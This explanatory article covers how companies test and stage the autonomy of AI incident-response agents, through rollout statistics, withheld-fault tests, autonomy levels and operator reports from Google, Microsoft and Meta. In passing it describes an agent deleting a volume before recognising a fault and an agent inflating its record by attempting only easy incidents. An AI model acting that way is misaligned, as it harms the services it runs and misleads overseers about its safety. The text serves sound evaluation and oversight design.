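The controlled rollout needs many incidents to detect rare harm. If engineers make 1 per cent of incidents worse and the agent makes 2 per cent worse, the company needs about 2,300 incidents in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial can show that the agent is faster, but not that it is equally safe. The company also has to count every incident that fell within the envelope, including those the agent passed to a person. Otherwise, the agent can look better by attempting only the easy ones.

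#### Withholding whole families of faults

Replaying ordinary incidents mostly tests what the agent has seen before. To test it on unfamiliar ones, the company can withhold a whole family of faults, such as every storage fault:

1. Engineers remove the family from the agent's records, runbooks and stored lessons.
2. They reproduce several of its faults on a test system, giving the agent the same permissions it would have in production.
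3. They record whether the agent acted or escalated, and whether its actions made the service worse.
4. They restore the records and repeat the test with another family.

Removing a single fault from the agent's records is not enough, because they may still contain a nearly identical one. This test measures the damage an agent does, whereas the earlier detector test measured whether the detector raised an alarm. An agent can therefore pass without recognising a storage fault if it makes only one harmless restart, but it fails if it deletes a volume before recognising the fault. Zhao and colleagues also recommend counting a well-judged escalation as a correct result, and penalising an unsupported attempt to change the system much more than an unnecessary query.

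The number of families limits what the test can show. If an agent does no harm in any of ten families, it could still do harm in as many as 26 per cent of all families. The faults are also missing only from the agent's local records. The model may have learned about them in pretraining, and engineers can't remove that knowledge.

Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating further tests near the edge of the operating envelope, where failures are more likely. Engineers might delay the telemetry, corrupt a stored lesson, or make the logging service fail after the third of five checks. Such a test could reveal a weakness that might easily go unnoticed in ten thousand routine restarts.

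#### When the evidence expires

Evidence that an agent can safely act alone applies only to the agent and system that were tested. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes. Zhao and colleagues would also return an agent to shadow running if its telemetry coverage changes or it attempts more unsupported actions. If a company lets its provider update the model automatically, its evidence may stop applying even though the company changed nothing itself.

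The need to repeat trials after each new model or migration is another reason to prefer actions that do little damage. Engineers can repeat 20 trials of the staged settings change each time, but they can't collect another 1,500 trials of a deletion. When only the model has changed, replaying the old incidents is a quick first check. After a migration, those incidents come from the old system, so engineers need new trials.

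Google runs such checks every night on recent incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that a proposed repair counts as correct only if its details, such as the program and version to roll back, exactly match data that experts have verified. This strict test can show whether a new version of the agent has got worse. However, it can count a better repair as wrong because the engineers did not choose it, and recent incidents may include few rare faults.

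### What operators reported in 2026

Large operators have begun to describe how they use agents, but their published results concern speed much more than harm.

| Operator | What the agent may do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Act alone in minor incidents, but ask before critical operations | Its AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents |
| Microsoft | Read freely and ask before each change, with deletions blocked | Its agent resolves "up to 50%" of incidents without people |
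| Meta | Investigate and propose repairs | Its investigation agent cuts the time from detection to mitigation by 60 per cent |

Google defines five levels of autonomy, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the agent manages an incident from start to finish. At L2, the agent carries out a change after a person approves it, and at L3 it acts alone in well-defined situations. To move up to L3, it needs a sustained and statistically significant record on expert-verified incidents. This broadly follows the staged path, and people still handle unfamiliar situations at L3. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often repairs made at L3 succeed or how many cause harm.

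In the best-controlled result for agents, a randomised comparison, suggesting a likely cause to engineers reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 per cent. This benefit required no write access, though it is smaller than those reported in less controlled accounts.

Microsoft's figures are harder to interpret. *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (Microsoft, 2026) says that the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services. Four days earlier, the company's article on restricting the environment described a rule requiring human approval for every change. Both could be true if many incidents need no change or if some services use different rules, but neither article explains this. The "up to 50%" figure is also a maximum rather than an average.

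In *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, AbdulAziz (2026) reports that the Azure App Service team cut its mitigation time from an average of 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. An 810-fold reduction suggests that the agent may be handling easier incidents than people did, or that the team measures the two times differently. Without a randomized comparison, we can't tell how much of the reduction is due to the agent.

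*Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (@Scale, 2026) reports that Meta's agent has handled more than 1,000 incidents and matches senior engineers about 80 per cent of the time. Another @Scale account of the project (2026) describes how engineers encode which signals to check and in what order. If every disagreement were an error, the agent's error rate of about 20 per cent would be acceptable for the low-risk restart but too high for the staged settings change. The agent is therefore useful for advice, and it may be safe to let it take a few actions alone.

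### The case against narrow envelopes

Waiting for approval also does harm, because the incident continues in the meantime. @Scale describes a settings change at Meta in December 2024 that took more than 50 engineers 28 hours to recover from. The speaker asks what would have happened if an agent had detected the problem within seconds and proposed a rollback. Nobody knows, but an engineer might well have approved it, and a restriction that delayed a correct repair by hours would have done serious harm.

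Small delays add up too. Suppose the agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time handles 400 suitable settings changes a year. Each change costs an average of $1,380 if the agent acts alone in stages and $2,000 if it waits for approval, so requiring approval for all of them would waste $248,000 a year, not counting lost sleep. Microsoft argues that if every meaningful change needs approval, people are still operating the system "one click at a time". They may also stop reading the requests carefully.

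The strict limits in the table are based on a fixed waiting cost of $2,000. If an outage costs $10,000 a minute and an engineer needs 15 minutes to respond, waiting costs $150,000, and the acceptable error rate for changing all 100 servers at once rises from 2 to 60 per cent. An agent should therefore have different limits during this outage than when it handles a slow report at midnight.

But an emergency also makes acting riskier. A severe outage is more likely to involve several faults, so the agent is more likely to be wrong, and the system has less spare capacity to absorb a mistake. The harm from waiting can't justify an action when nobody knows how often it goes wrong or how much damage it can do. It's better to prepare a separate emergency envelope that lets the agent take actions to contain the damage, such as pausing a rollout, switching off an optional feature or limiting incoming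 traffic. The agent can take these actions without knowing the exact cause. Limiting traffic turns some customers away, so engineers have to decide in advance how much the agent may block and for how long.

An agent confined to a narrow envelope may do little that a script couldn't. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter article on Google's approach, Malesevic and Heiser advise against replacing conventional automation that already works. If high memory use always calls for the same restart, a fixed rule is cheaper and easier to test. An agent is more useful when the evidence varies but the repair is always one of a few tested actions, because it can investigate freely before choosing one. Zhao and colleagues expect greater autonomy to come from many such narrow envelopes rather than from one agent with general authority.

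Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to artificially preserve the manual skills of engineers, who remain responsible for everything outside the envelopes. They want engineers to concentrate on designing safeguards and supervising agents. Bainbridge's argument supports preserving these skills, and Google's own L3 still relies on people for unfamiliar incidents. As long as agents hand these incidents over to engineers, a company that widens its envelopes also has to pay for engineers to practice regularly.
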